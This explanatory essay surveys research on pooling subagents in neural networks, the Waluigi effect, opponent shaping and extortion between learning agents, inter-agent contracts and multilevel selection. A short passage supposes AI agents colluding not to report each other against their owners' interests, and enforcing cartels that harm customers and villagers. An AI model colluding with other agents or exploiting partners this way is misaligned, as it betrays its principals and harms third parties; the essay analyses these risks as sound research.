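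A reader suggested avoiding human values and building AI that does what people say without causing damage, arguing that damage is simpler to define. Another replied that people also disagree about damage, such as whether some kinds of surgery harm a body or improve it.

### Agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove theorems about the relation between parts and wholes. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over possible outcomes. As in active inference, a high probability means that the agent both expects and favours the outcome. For example, an agent that likes cats gives a high probability to seeing itself stroke one.

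Lee and colleagues define the utility of an outcome as the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent gives it, because developers train language models to give a high log-probability to the training text.

To combine agents, they use *logarithmic pooling*:

*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × *P*₂(*o*)^β₂ × … ÷ *Z*

The pooled probability of each outcome *o* is the product of the agents' probabilities, each raised to the power of that agent's weight β, divided by *Z*. The weights sum to 1, and dividing by *Z* makes the pooled probabilities sum to 1 too. *Linear pooling* instead takes the weighted average of the probabilities.

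Taking logarithms shows that, apart from a constant, the whole's utility is the weighted sum of its parts' utilities, as in Harsanyi. The whole chooses outcomes with higher sums more often, but doesn't always choose the highest. This does little to help the merged firms divide their 10 units of water, because with equal weights every division has the same sum and the pool picks one at random.

Logarithmic pooling also gives each part with positive weight a veto, because if the part gives an outcome zero probability, the pool does too. Replacing a part with several copies that split its weight leaves the pool unchanged, so copying a part doesn't increase its influence.

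An agent's *welfare gap* measures whether it gains by joining:

Δ = (its average score when the whole decides) − (its average score when it decides alone)

Suppose one part of a person wants to spend Saturday working and another wants to go to a party. Each nearly rules out the other's plan, but both would also enjoy a walk. The two parts have equal weight.

| Who decides | Work | Walk | Party | Average score of the work part |
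|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work part alone | 0.3999 | 0.6 | 0.0001 | −0.674 |
| Party part alone | 0.0001 | 0.6 | 0.3999 | −3.990 |
| Both, logarithmic pool | 0.010 | 0.979 | 0.010 | −0.605 |
| Both, linear pool | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −2.332 |

For work, the pool multiplies the square roots of 0.3999 and 0.0001 to get 0.0063. It gets the same result for the party and 0.6 for the walk. Dividing each product by their total, 0.6126, gives the pooled probabilities. The work part's score rises from −0.674 to −0.605, a welfare gap of 0.069. The party part gains the same amount because its distribution is the mirror image.

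Both parts gain because the two near-vetoes rule out almost everything except the walk, which both parts rate highest. Linear pooling is like picking a part at random and letting it decide. The work part's score is then the average of −0.674 and −3.990, so the occasional party lowers its score far more than the other outcomes raise it.

### Who can gain from joining

Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling cannot make one agent better off without making another worse off, for any number of outcomes. An average of different distributions is more uncertain than the distributions are on average, and uncertainty lowers the agents' scores.

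Logarithmic pooling also can't benefit both agents when there are only two outcomes. Suppose one agent gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights, the pool gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, and both agents' scores fall from −0.500 to −0.916. Both agents can't gain when they favour the same outcome either. If they give it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the pool gives it about 0.79, which raises the less confident agent's score and lowers the other's.

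With three or more outcomes, groups in which everyone gains do exist, as on the Saturday of the walk, because a third outcome gives the parts something to agree on. Voting is roughly the opposite, since majority rule works well with two options but can produce circular rankings with three.

Not all agents can find such an arrangement. Suppose there are three outcomes, and two agents each give 0.8 to a different favourite and 0.1 to each of the other outcomes. Both lose by joining, whatever their weights, because the pool gives each favourite less than 0.8. Lee and colleagues prove that incompatible groups exist for any number of agents.

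A parent agent can also gain without all of its subagents gaining. In the Saturday example, the work part could itself consist of two subagents with equal weight. The first gives work a probability of about 0.8 and a walk about 0.2, while the second gives work 0.1 and the walk 0.9. Pooled, they make exactly the work part in the table. When the work part joins the party part, the second subagent's score rises from −0.325 to −0.236, but the first's falls from −0.502 to −1.666. The person behaves the same way on Saturday whether one counts two parts or three, but the loss is visible only when one counts three.

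Lee and colleagues prove that, in a group where every member gains, it is always possible to split a member so that one of the new subagents loses. So although the pooled behaviour is scale-free in their theory, whether everybody gains depends on the level of analysis. A firm may gain by joining a cartel while one of its departments loses, and an analysis of firms alone would miss this. However, if the subagents differ only slightly from a parent that gains, they gain too.

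Another theorem shows that any agent that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of distinct subagents, in endless ways. For example, an agent that picks between two outcomes by a fair coin toss could consist of two parts that give the first outcome probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, or of more extreme parts that give it 0.99 and 0.01. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show which subagents a real mind contains, and finding them in a language model requires evidence from inside the model.

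The welfare gap also uses a low baseline. It compares the whole's behaviour with that of an agent that chooses at random according to its own probabilities. The work part could score −0.511 alone by going for a walk every Saturday, which is better than the −0.605 it gets from the pool. An agent's score is highest when its favourite outcome always happens, so no agent could gain by joining a group if the baseline were an agent that always chose its favourite. The theorems identify which groups are better for all their members than acting at random alone, but that advantage is a weak reason to expect a coalition to last.

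### Luigi and Waluigi

The *Waluigi effect* is an informal name for the observation that training a chatbot to have a good trait can make the opposite trait easier to bring out. "Luigi" is the well-behaved character and "Waluigi" its hostile counterpart. Lee and colleagues model both as components of the pool and ask what happens if training raises Luigi's weight while the model's overall behaviour must stay close to what it was.

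Weight must then shift to offset Luigi, either towards components that oppose it or away from components that support it. Lee and colleagues emphasise the first possibility and conclude that strengthening Luigi also strengthens Waluigi.

This conclusion is stronger than the mathematics allows. The paper singles out a case with only one opposing component, in which no supporting component loses weight. But the weights have to sum to 1, so if Luigi gains weight and none of its supporters loses any, Waluigi must lose some, and the increase the paper derives can't occur. Training can also strengthen Luigi without helping Waluigi. If the model has another component with exactly Luigi's preferences, training can move weight from that component to Luigi without changing the model's behaviour. The broader theorem holds, but it doesn't determine which kind of offset occurs.

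A second theorem concerns the best way to make a set of bad outcomes less likely when training is limited to small changes in the model. Bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces their probability more than strengthening Luigi alone, because suppression can then act directly on the bad component. The comparison leaves out the risk of strengthening a hostile character in the process, which a developer would have to consider.

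Lee and colleagues note that their results assume a finite list of outcomes, and that the Waluigi analysis uses approximations that hold only for small changes. They describe "persona", "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as heuristic names for components of a probability model, which need not match any identifiable circuit or character in a real system. They offer the theorems as a baseline for reasoning and did not test them on trained models.

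### Actions, strategy and learning

Logarithmic pooling meets Kulveit's first requirement better than the older theories do, because it takes distributions as input and produces a distribution. It only partly meets the third, because it cannot separate what an agent expects from what it wants. Real agents often predict an outcome in order to prevent it, but if part of the firm's planning system predicts with 90% confidence that the wells will run dry, the theory treats that prediction as a strong preference for dry wells.

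The model leaves out actions for a similar reason. An agent only draws an outcome from its distribution. It doesn't choose between steps with uncertain results, gather information or plan, and the analysis covers one moment at a time. This may be reasonable for a language model generating its next word, but it poorly describes a firm deciding how deep to drill.

The theorems about pooling also assume that the parts don't act strategically. For the agents with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and of 0.2 and 0.8, honest pooling gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. If the first agent instead reports a probability of 0.99 for its favourite outcome, the pool gives that outcome 0.83. By its true preferences, the first agent's score rises from −0.916 to −0.455, which is better than acting alone, while the other agent's falls to −1.377. The other agent then has a reason to exaggerate too. Ngo's work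 on incentive-compatible procedures tries to prevent such exaggeration.

Strategy can also help groups that the theorems rule out. Suppose two parts draw lots to decide whose plan to follow. Each gives a probability of 0.35 to a favourite of its own, 0.33 to a second choice that they share, 0.16 to each of two lesser options of its own, and almost nothing to anything else. If each proposes its favourite, each has an even chance of getting an outcome that it scores very low. If both propose the shared second choice, each scores −1.11, compared with −1.32 when acting alone. They could not both gain under linear pooling, because each part's plan is then a random draw from its own distribution and the parts can't agree to change it.

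The most serious gap for a vertical game theory is that it treats the parts as fixed. It takes the weights as given and doesn't describe how a whole reshapes its members. Suppose a follower with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 joins a movement that acts on probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The follower's score drops from −0.500 to −1.471. If the movement then converts the follower to its own view, the welfare gap becomes zero, and by this measure the follower has lost nothing. One could still measure the loss by the follower's old wishes, but the theory has no rule for when those should count.

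## How learning agents change what other agents learn

The payoff tables and pooling rules so far describe agents with fixed goals and habits. But if two pumping agents meet season after season and learn from the results, each one's behaviour affects what the other learns. *Opponent shaping* is learning that takes this influence into account. In this field, "opponent" means any other player, including a partner. Some researchers instead change the payoffs by letting agents pay each other or sign contracts.

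### Why independent learners end up overdrawing

Suppose the two firms' agents play the shared-supply game every season, and each adjusts its behaviour in the direction that raises its own firm's profit. For simplicity, B's agent restrains with probability *y* regardless of past play. A's agent responds only to the previous season, restraining with probability *r* if B's agent restrained and *p* if it overdrew. All three probabilities start at 0.5.

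Over many seasons A restrains in a share *x* = *ry* + *p*(1 − *y*) of them. The average profits are:

A's profit = 1 + 2*y* − *x*

B's profit = 1 + 2*x* − *y*

An *independent learner*, also called a naive learner, treats the other agent's behavior as fixed. If A takes *y* as given, any increase in *r* or *p* only adds to *x* and costs A money. The slope of A's profit is −*y* for *r* and −(1 − *y*) for *p*. Both slopes are −0.5 at the start, so A learns to restrain less often after both good and bad seasons.

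B's slope is 2(*r* − *p*) − 1, which is positive only if B's restraint raises A's chance of restraint next season by more than 50 percentage points. At the start, B's restraint has no effect on A, so B's slope is −1 and B also restrains less. Both end up overdrawing every season and earning 1 each.

Repetition makes a better outcome possible. If A copied B's last move (*r* = 1, *p* = 0), B's slope would be +1 and B would learn to restrain itself. But A never moves towards that policy, because the benefit comes from a change in B that A's calculation leaves out.

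### LOLA

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, added the missing effect. Their method, LOLA, starts from the same slope that an independent learner uses. It then predicts the other agent's next update. If B is an independent learner with step size *η*, its restraint will change by

Δ*y* = *η* × [2(*r* − *p*) − 1]

A LOLA agent tries to do well against B as B will be after this update. For small steps, A's profit will then be roughly its present profit plus Δ*y* times the slope of A's profit in *y*. Working out how this sum changes with A's own policy gives the LOLA rule:

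A's update = *δ* × (slope of A's profit in A's policy) + *δη* × (slope of A's profit in B's policy) × (effect of A's policy on B's slope)

Here *δ* is A's own step size. At the start, one unit more of *y* is worth 2 to A. Raising *r* by one unit would raise B's slope by 2, and raising *p* would lower it by 2. With *η* = 0.25, and leaving out the common factor *δ*, the terms are:

| A's chance of restraining | Ordinary term | Extra term | Total |
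|---|---|---|---|
| After B restrains (*r*) | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| After B overdraws (*p*) | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

A therefore moves towards rewarding restraint and punishing overdrawing. This is close to *tit-for-tat*, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Once *r* − *p* passes 0.5, B starts to restrain itself more, even though B still learns independently. A's influence depends on its memory. If A couldn't react to what B did last season, LOLA's extra term would be zero in this game.

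Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs were the shared-supply payoffs minus 3. With the 3 added back, two independent learners earned an average of 1.02 per round over 50 training runs, and two LOLA agents earned 1.94. The LOLA agents' play matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the independent learners. When a LOLA agent was paired with an independent learner, it earned 1.72 and its partner earned 1.46, so both earned more than independent learners did when paired with each other. A more elaborate agent that expected its opponent to use LOLA gained nothing from that expectation.

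These results date from 2017 and rest on strong assumptions. A LOLA agent needs to know the other agent's payoffs, learning rule and policy parameters. Foerster and colleagues relaxed the last requirement in the Coin Game, where two agents collect coins on a small grid. Any coin earns a point, but when an agent takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses two points. With full access to each other's parameters, LOLA agents picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to infer each other's policy from behaviour, the share fell to about 60%.

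LOLA is also inconsistent when both agents use it, because each wrongly assumes that the other is an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) describes such agents as "arrogant" because they expect to shape the other's learning without having to adapt to being shaped.

### How attempts to exploit can end in cooperation

It was unclear for years why LOLA agents cooperate, since each tries only to increase its own reward. The sums above suggest that they would not. Suppose A has learned tit-for-tat and B now always restrains. The ordinary term for *r* is −1 and the extra term is only 0.5, so A starts to overdraw sometimes even after B has restrained.

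Suppose A restrains 60% of the time after B restrains, and never after B overdraws. B's slope is still positive, at 0.2, so B learns to restrain every season. A then earns 2.4 and B earns 1.2. Game theorists call such a policy *extortion* because it gives the victim just enough reason to keep cooperating.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that agents can come to cooperate by first learning to extort. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, agents that took others' learning into account learned to extort independent learners. When two of these extortionists played each other, they gradually became cooperative. An extortion policy rewards the other player for cooperating more, so when both agents use one, each learns to cooperate more.

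Learning-aware agents came to cooperate only in groups that also included independent learners. Interacting with independent learners moved them from mutual defection towards extortion, and interacting with each other moved them from extortion towards cooperation. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because no agent could watch another learn and so discover that its own behaviour affected that learning.

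The same explanation applies to LOLA. When each agent predicts only a few of the other's updates, the predicted opponent stays close to the real one, which is also trying to shape its opponent's learning, and the two agents cooperate. If they predict many updates, the predicted opponent comes to resemble an ordinary learner that can be exploited, so both agents try to extort each other and do badly.

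The algorithm that Meulemans and colleagues propose needs much less information than LOLA. It assumes that the other agents learn from batches of games, but it doesn't need their parameters or learning rules. The agent remembers a long series of games and trains on its total reward over the series, so the later benefits of teaching its partner count as ordinary reward. The researchers also tested the algorithm in a game where two agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and each can temporarily freeze the other. Agents trained this way divided the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less often than agents trained by earlier methods.

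A strict division between independent and learning-aware agents is artificial, and *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) does without it. The agents in its experiment were sequence models, the type of network behind language models. Such models can learn *in context*, adapting to what has happened so far in an interaction without any change to their weights. Each agent played half of its 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random, without being told which it was facing. The agents learned to cooperate under two different training algorithms.

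The researchers then studied the steps of this process separately. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to infer its opponent's strategy and adapt to it within a single game. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it. When the researchers trained two such extortionists against each other, both became cooperative. So the same agent can learn quickly within a game, which makes it open to extortion, and slowly across games, which lets it learn to extort others.

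Cooperation disappeared when the agents trained only with each other. It also disappeared when they were told whom they were facing, including the exact strategy of any fixed opponent, because they then had no need to learn in context. This could be a problem in practice, as firms' agents usually know whom they are dealing with. But the experiment doesn't show whether cooperation would survive among agents that know each other's names and not their strategies, which is much less information. Weis and colleagues present their method as a scalable path to cooperation for larger models, but their evidence comes from small networks in one two-player game, with a mix of partners that the researchers chose.

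### Shaping language models

LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much cheaper rule. It uses the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is for an agent than what it could expect on average at that point. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage with:

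own advantage now + *βγ* × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × (other agent's advantage now)

The number *γ* discounts more distant rewards, and *β* sets the strength of the extra term. Training favours actions that help the other agent if recent play has gone well for the learning agent, and actions that hurt the other agent if it has gone badly. Suppose restraint now has an advantage of −1 for firm A and 2 for firm B, with *β* = 1 and *γ* = 0.9. If last season went better than expected for A by 1, the sum is −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.62, and A learns to restrain. If last season went worse than expected by 1, the sum is −2.62.

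The rule assumes that the other agent tries to maximise its own reward and follows a particular formula for choosing better actions more often. Duque and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, LOLA's extra term has a similar form.

In one test of the rule, seven agents played a game in which they harvested apples that grow back only if some are left nearby. Five were copies of the trained agent and two were greedy agents. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a greedy reference agent scores 1, the copies scored 1.63, and the next best method scored 0.94. The result somewhat overstates the method's performance because it comes from the best of ten training runs.

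Duque and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards in a bargaining game. These agents did well with each other but never learned to retaliate when ordinary self-interested agents exploited them. An agent at the shared supply that maximises total profit has the same weakness if the neighbour's agent does not do the same. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a version of the rule for more than two agents, which sums the other agents' advantages.

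In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran reproduction tests on earlier methods before entering them in a tournament. They left out Advantage Alignment because it failed these tests.

However, a team that includes Duque has used it successfully on language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first trained several open models by ordinary reinforcement learning in three games: a prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels, a game of dividing hats, books and balls, and a game of dividing coins in which the players can talk. The models were fairly cooperative at first, but their rewards fell to the level of greedy play in all three games. Some of the resulting agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that had no such training and was too cooperative.

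With Advantage Alignment, the models learned to cooperate and to punish greed. A fixed copy of one also held up against a new agent trained to beat it. The method needs the other player's advantages only during training. Developers get these by having the model play against itself and its earlier versions, so a firm could train such an agent without seeing a competitor's accounts. The firm would still have to test whether the agent's good behaviour carries over to competitors trained in other ways.

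### When shaping becomes exploitation

An agent that can steer another's learning can steer it toward bad outcomes. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) demonstrates this most clearly, using two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. One copy learned after every 20-round game, while the other, the shaper, learned only after a series of five games, so it could see how its partner had changed. The shaper knew the game's payoffs and saw the last round and a running count of past outcomes, but it had no access to its partner's parameters.

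| Game | Two independent learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, where both players do best by hunting a stag together but either can settle for a hare alone, the shaper's influence helped both players. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner would have earned at least 1 by defecting every time. The shaper cooperated often at first, held its cooperation at a lower level for a while, and then slowly withdrew most of the rest while its partner went on cooperating. A partner that had fully worked out its best reply would not have kept cooperating.

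Garcia Segura and colleagues also got mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by giving the shaper an extra reward for it. The partner, whose payoff rules did not change, earned 2.86. So the same technique left the partner far better or far worse off than before, depending on what the shaper was rewarded for.

The newest method needs even less knowledge of the other player. Lee, Wang and colleagues used an automated search to find DUOS, a learning rule that uses only the moves an agent sees and its own rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, an independent learner paired with DUOS came to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS fixed from the start at its final policy, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS's exploitation of the learner therefore depended on changing its own behaviour as the learner adapted.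 Two copies of DUOS reached 99.8% mutual cooperation.

Opponent shaping often leads to little exploitation when both sides can shape, but the tournament included an exception, the game of chicken. In this game, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, but both lose most if neither swerves. Two older shaping methods that had trained only against independent learners had learned never to swerve. They scored worst of all against copies of themselves, and they mostly crashed when they met DUOS, which didn't give way either.

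Learners sometimes benefit from being shaped, as independent learners did in the LOLA experiment and the river-cleaning game. But a firm with a weaker AI has no guarantee of this. In the shared-supply example, it could at least have its agent return to overdrawing whenever average profit fell below 1, since overdrawing always earns at least that much. Few real dealings offer a fallback with such a clear minimum profit.

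### Payments between learners

An agent can influence others by giving them rewards, instead of through its moves in the game. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an escape room. Two agents want to leave by a door worth 10 points, but it opens only if one of them pulls a lever and loses a point. Neither pulls it unless the agent at the door gives the other points for doing so.

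Agents rarely learn to influence others with rewards through ordinary reinforcement learning, even if giving a reward is one of their possible actions. Giving a reward reduces the giver's own reward immediately, but the benefit comes only after the recipient has learned from it, often several games later. Yang and colleagues therefore give each agent a separate *incentive function*, which sets how much reward it gives for each action the others take. As in LOLA, the agent calculates how a reward would change the recipient's next update, and how that change would affect the agent's own reward. To do this, it must observe or estimate the others' actions and rewards, and know that they learn by reinforcement.

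Restraint at the shared supply costs firm B 1 and is worth 2 to firm A. If A pays B 1.5 for restraining, each gains 0.5. If both firms make this offer, then both restrain, the payments cancel out, and each earns 2. Yang and colleagues prove that two of their agents will reach mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if they can calculate the effects of their payments exactly.

But once B has restrained itself, A would save 1.5 by not paying. The simulation avoids this problem because the incentive function pays out automatically until its next update. Two firms would need a way to enforce their promises.

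### Binding contracts

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let agents sign binding contracts before they play. A contract moves reward from one agent to another, depending on what they do. One agent proposes it and any other can veto it. Agents that sign can still take any action, because the contract changes only their payoffs.

Suppose the firms agree that whoever overdraws pays *t* to the other. If both overdraw, the payments cancel.

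| | Firm B restrains | Firm B overdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A restrains** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets *t*, B gets 3 − *t* |
| **Firm A overdraws** | A gets 3 − *t*, B gets *t* | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 2 by restraining and 3 − *t* by overdrawing, so a transfer of at least 1 removes the gain from overdrawing. If B overdraws, A gets *t* by restraining and 1 by overdrawing. When *t* is exactly 1, A is indifferent in both cases, and mutual overdrawing is still a Nash equilibrium. When *t* is above 1, A does better by restraining whatever B does. Christoffersen and colleagues use 1.5 in their example, where each payoff is 3 lower than here. Both firms should sign the contract, since each can expect 2 with it and 1 without it.

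Neither firm pays anything if both keep to the contract, whereas under Willis and colleagues' scheme each firm always passes on a share of its profit. But the contract requires someone to be able to see who overdrew. As with the regulator's fine, *t* has to be larger if overdrawing can go unnoticed. If meters catch it only half the time, for instance, *t* has to be above 2.

The main theorem in *Get It in Writing* is much more general. It covers any game in which the agents can see everything that matters and one of them can propose a contract from a rich enough set. The agents in such a game achieve the highest possible total reward in every equilibrium without empty threats.

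The proof also shows that the proposer can take nearly all the gain from a contract, by charging the others for signing until they are barely better off signing than not. At the shared supply, firm B gets 1 without a contract, so firm A can propose a contract with a signing fee of 1. Both then restrain themselves, and A ends up with 3 and B with 1. Letting both firms make proposals might make the split fairer, but the theorem would no longer hold, because each might steer the game to strengthen its bargaining position. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers who care about fairness could limit the size of transfers, though this might reduce the total.

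Experiments tested contracts among two, four and eight agents in five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward at every group size, while agents that could only make voluntary gifts did much worse. In a harder game with a polluted river, standard training failed for the larger groups because the agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to play under them. Training the agents under randomly chosen contracts before letting them propose and accept their own mostly solved this problem.

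In their traffic example, payments solve a problem that reciprocity can't. An ambulance is stuck behind a line of cars, and it loses 100 for each moment of delay, while a car loses only 1. Letting the ambulance through is best overall, but the cars lose by it and may never meet the ambulance again, so they can't rely on it to return the favour. A contract lets the ambulance pay them to make way.

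The researchers wrote the terms of these contracts by hand and let the agents choose only the amount, but language models can write their own terms. In *CoopEval* (2026), each agent drafts a contract and the group picks one by approval voting. Agents must accept a contract before it takes effect, a requirement the paper supports by citing an earlier proof that unilateral commitments to side payments don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) compares agreements written in ordinary language with agreements written as code. Code leaves less room for dispute about what the agents agreed to, which matters when an outside authority has to enforce the agreement.

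### Whose goals the agents hold

Shaping and contracts change what agents do but take the agents' goals as given. This is fine if each agent serves its firm, but if the agents have goals of their own, the same methods help them pursue those goals.

For instance, the pumping agents whose only goal is to pump could use opponent shaping to maintain their agreement not to report each other, which would harm their owners. Each could learn to stay silent as long as the other does, and to report the other if it breaks the agreement.

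Contracts have a similar problem even when every agent is faithful, because the firms' selling agents could use a contract to enforce a price cartel. The cartel counts as the best outcome under the theorem if it maximizes the firms' total profit, because customers are not players in the game.

The villagers are in the same position as the customers. Suppose the firms could drill a deeper well that earns them 2.5 each but leaves the villagers 3 worse off. The deep well is worth 2 to everyone combined and mutual restraint is worth 4, but the firms would agree in a contract to drill the well because their own total is 5 instead of 4. The villagers' losses would count if the villagers had their own agent with the right to propose or veto contracts, but somebody would first have to give them that right.

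## How groups with shared goals form in evolution and in simulation

Opponent shaping and contracts can make cooperation worthwhile for agents that keep their own goals. The cells of a body cooperate without either, because evolution has shaped them to keep the body alive and reproducing. A few researchers hope that artificial learners could come to share goals in a similar way, and the start-up Softmax has based its whole plan for AI alignment on this idea.

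### How cells came to work for a body

Every animal descends from single cells that fed and divided on their own. *Design for an Individual* points out that all individuals consist of parts that used to be individuals. Biologists call the change from separate individuals to parts of a larger one an *evolutionary transition in individuality*. Griesemer and Shavit (2023), in *Scaffolding individuality*, describe it as individuals losing the capacity to reproduce independently when they become part of a new collective that reproduces. The usual examples include multicellular bodies, the bacteria that became mitochondria inside larger cells, and insect colonies whose workers leave reproduction to a queen.

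According to *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning*, the parts' interests must align before a transition in individuality can happen, either because the parts are related or because they do better together. Something must also keep those interests aligned afterwards, because selection continues at several levels, which can conflict.

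Much of the alignment between an animal's cells comes from their shared fate. Nearly all of the cells descend from one fertilised egg, so they carry almost the same genes, and only eggs and sperm pass those genes on. A skin cell that divides faster than its neighbours gains nothing lasting, because its descendants die with the body. A rare exception is a cancer of Tasmanian devils, which spreads to new animals when they bite each other. Cells also depend on each other because they have specialised roles. A muscle cell contracts and a liver cell breaks down toxins, but neither could survive for long on its own in the wild.

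Mutations still produce cells that multiply when they shouldn't. Many damaged cells destroy themselves, and the immune system kills some of those that don't. Cancer develops when these controls fail. A line of cells outgrows its neighbours, takes the body's resources and, if nothing stops it, kills the body it depends on. Insect colonies also police their members. Honeybee workers, for example, eat most of the eggs that other workers lay.

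### The Price equation for two levels

*Multi-level selection* acts on groups and on the individuals within them at the same time. For example, cancer cells do well within a body, but bodies with many cancer cells do worse than other bodies. An equation that George Price published in the 1970s separates the two effects.

Suppose a population consists of two groups of ten. Group 1 has 8 cooperators and group 2 has 2. Each individual's fitness, or number of offspring, is 1 plus 5 times its group's share of cooperators, minus 0.5 if it cooperates. Offspring behave like their parents and stay in the same group, and the parents die.

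| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators at the start** | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| **Offspring per cooperator** | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| **Offspring per non-cooperator** | 5 | 2 | 2.6 |
| **Cooperators among the offspring** | 36 of 46 (78.3%) | 3 of 19 (15.8%) | 39 of 65 (60%) |

Cooperators lose ground within both groups, yet their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 60%. This is possible because most cooperators live in the group that grows faster. For groups of equal size, the Price equation is:

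Δ*p* = Cov(*W*, *P*) ÷ *M* + Mean(*W* × Δ*P*) ÷ *M*

Here *p* is the share of cooperators in the whole population and *P* is their share in one group. *W* is a group's average fitness, *M* is the average fitness of the whole population, and Δ means the change over one generation. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if groups with more cooperators have more offspring.

The average fitness is 4.6 in group 1 and 1.9 in group 2, so *M* is 3.25. Each group's fitness is 1.35 away from this average, and each group's share of cooperators is 0.3 away from 0.5, in the same direction. The covariance is therefore 1.35 × 0.3 = 0.405, and dividing it by 3.25 gives +0.125 for selection between groups.

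Selection within groups lowers the share of cooperators by 0.0174 in group 1 and by 0.0421 in group 2. Multiplying each change by its group's fitness gives −0.08, and dividing that by 3.25 gives −0.025. The total change is 0.125 − 0.025 = 0.10, the rise from 50% to 60%.

The equation holds by definition for any population, so it can't predict what happens next without further assumptions. If the two groups stay separate and follow the same rules, the overall share of cooperators peaks at about 71% after four generations. By then nearly everyone belongs to group 1, where the share of cooperators is still falling, so the overall share falls towards zero.

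Cooperation therefore lasts only if something keeps the groups different from each other. Chance alone creates little difference between large groups. If half of a large population cooperates and individuals form groups of 100 at random, most groups will have close to 50 cooperators, and the overall share of cooperators drops from 50% to 46.5% in one generation. With random groups of ten, cooperators would exactly break even, because each one raises its own group's share of cooperators by a tenth and so gets back the 0.5 it gives up by cooperating. In animals, by contrast, most of the genetic variation is between bodies, because each body grows from a single cell and its cells start out almost identical.

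Policing can remove the advantage that non-cooperators have within a group. If the members of each group in the table punish non-cooperators by taking 0.5 from them as well, both types have the same number of offspring within a group. The share of cooperators then stays at 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and their overall share rises to 65%. This assumes that policing takes no effort. If it does, each member would prefer to leave it to the others, which is another social dilemma.

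The equation also assumes that individuals are already divided into groups. *Transitions in Individuality* distinguishes whether selection acts on existing groups from how individuals came to form those groups. For AI systems, the answer to the second question is often that a company decides which agents work together. The company can also select within teams, by keeping the agents with the best individual results, and between teams, by keeping the teams with the best joint results.

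### Evolving rewards for a group

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) applied selection at two levels to learning agents. Their agents were small by today's standards, but few experiments connect evolutionary biology to machine learning so directly.

Five agents at a time played one of two apple-collecting games, similar to those researchers later used to test opponent shaping. In Cleanup, somebody has to clean a polluted water supply for no reward, and in Harvest, players have to leave some apples on the trees. The agents could also punish each other, in which case the punisher lost 1 point and the target lost 50.

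Each agent had a *policy network*, which chose its moves and learned from rewards during play, and a much smaller *reward network*. The reward network added a reward or penalty to what the agent got from its own apples, based on how many points each of the five players had recently earned, with older points counting less. It stayed fixed during a game and evolved over many games through copying and small random changes.

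Wang and colleagues compared several ways of forming groups and selecting the reward networks:

| How agents got their extra rewards and partners | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No reward network | About 0 points for the group | About 400 points |
| Each agent has its own reward network, random partners | No better | Somewhat better |
| Each agent has its own reward network, partners of similar cooperativeness | Much better | Much better |
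| All five players share one reward network, random partners | Much better | Much better |

A group in Harvest gets 400 points if everyone collects apples as fast as possible. Matching agents with similar partners didn't help if the agents had no reward network, so they needed both concern for others and similar partners.

In the shared version, selection kept the reward networks whose groups earned the most in total and the policy networks whose own agents earned the most. The Price equation helps explain why this worked. When all five players have the same reward network, reward networks don't vary within a group, so a selfish one can't gain by exploiting generous partners. All selection on reward networks is therefore between groups, much as selection on the genes shared by a body's cells is between bodies. Matching similar agents has a similar but weaker effect, because it makes groups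 differ more from each other. It also requires a reliable sign of who is cooperative, such as the researchers' count of how often each agent cleaned.

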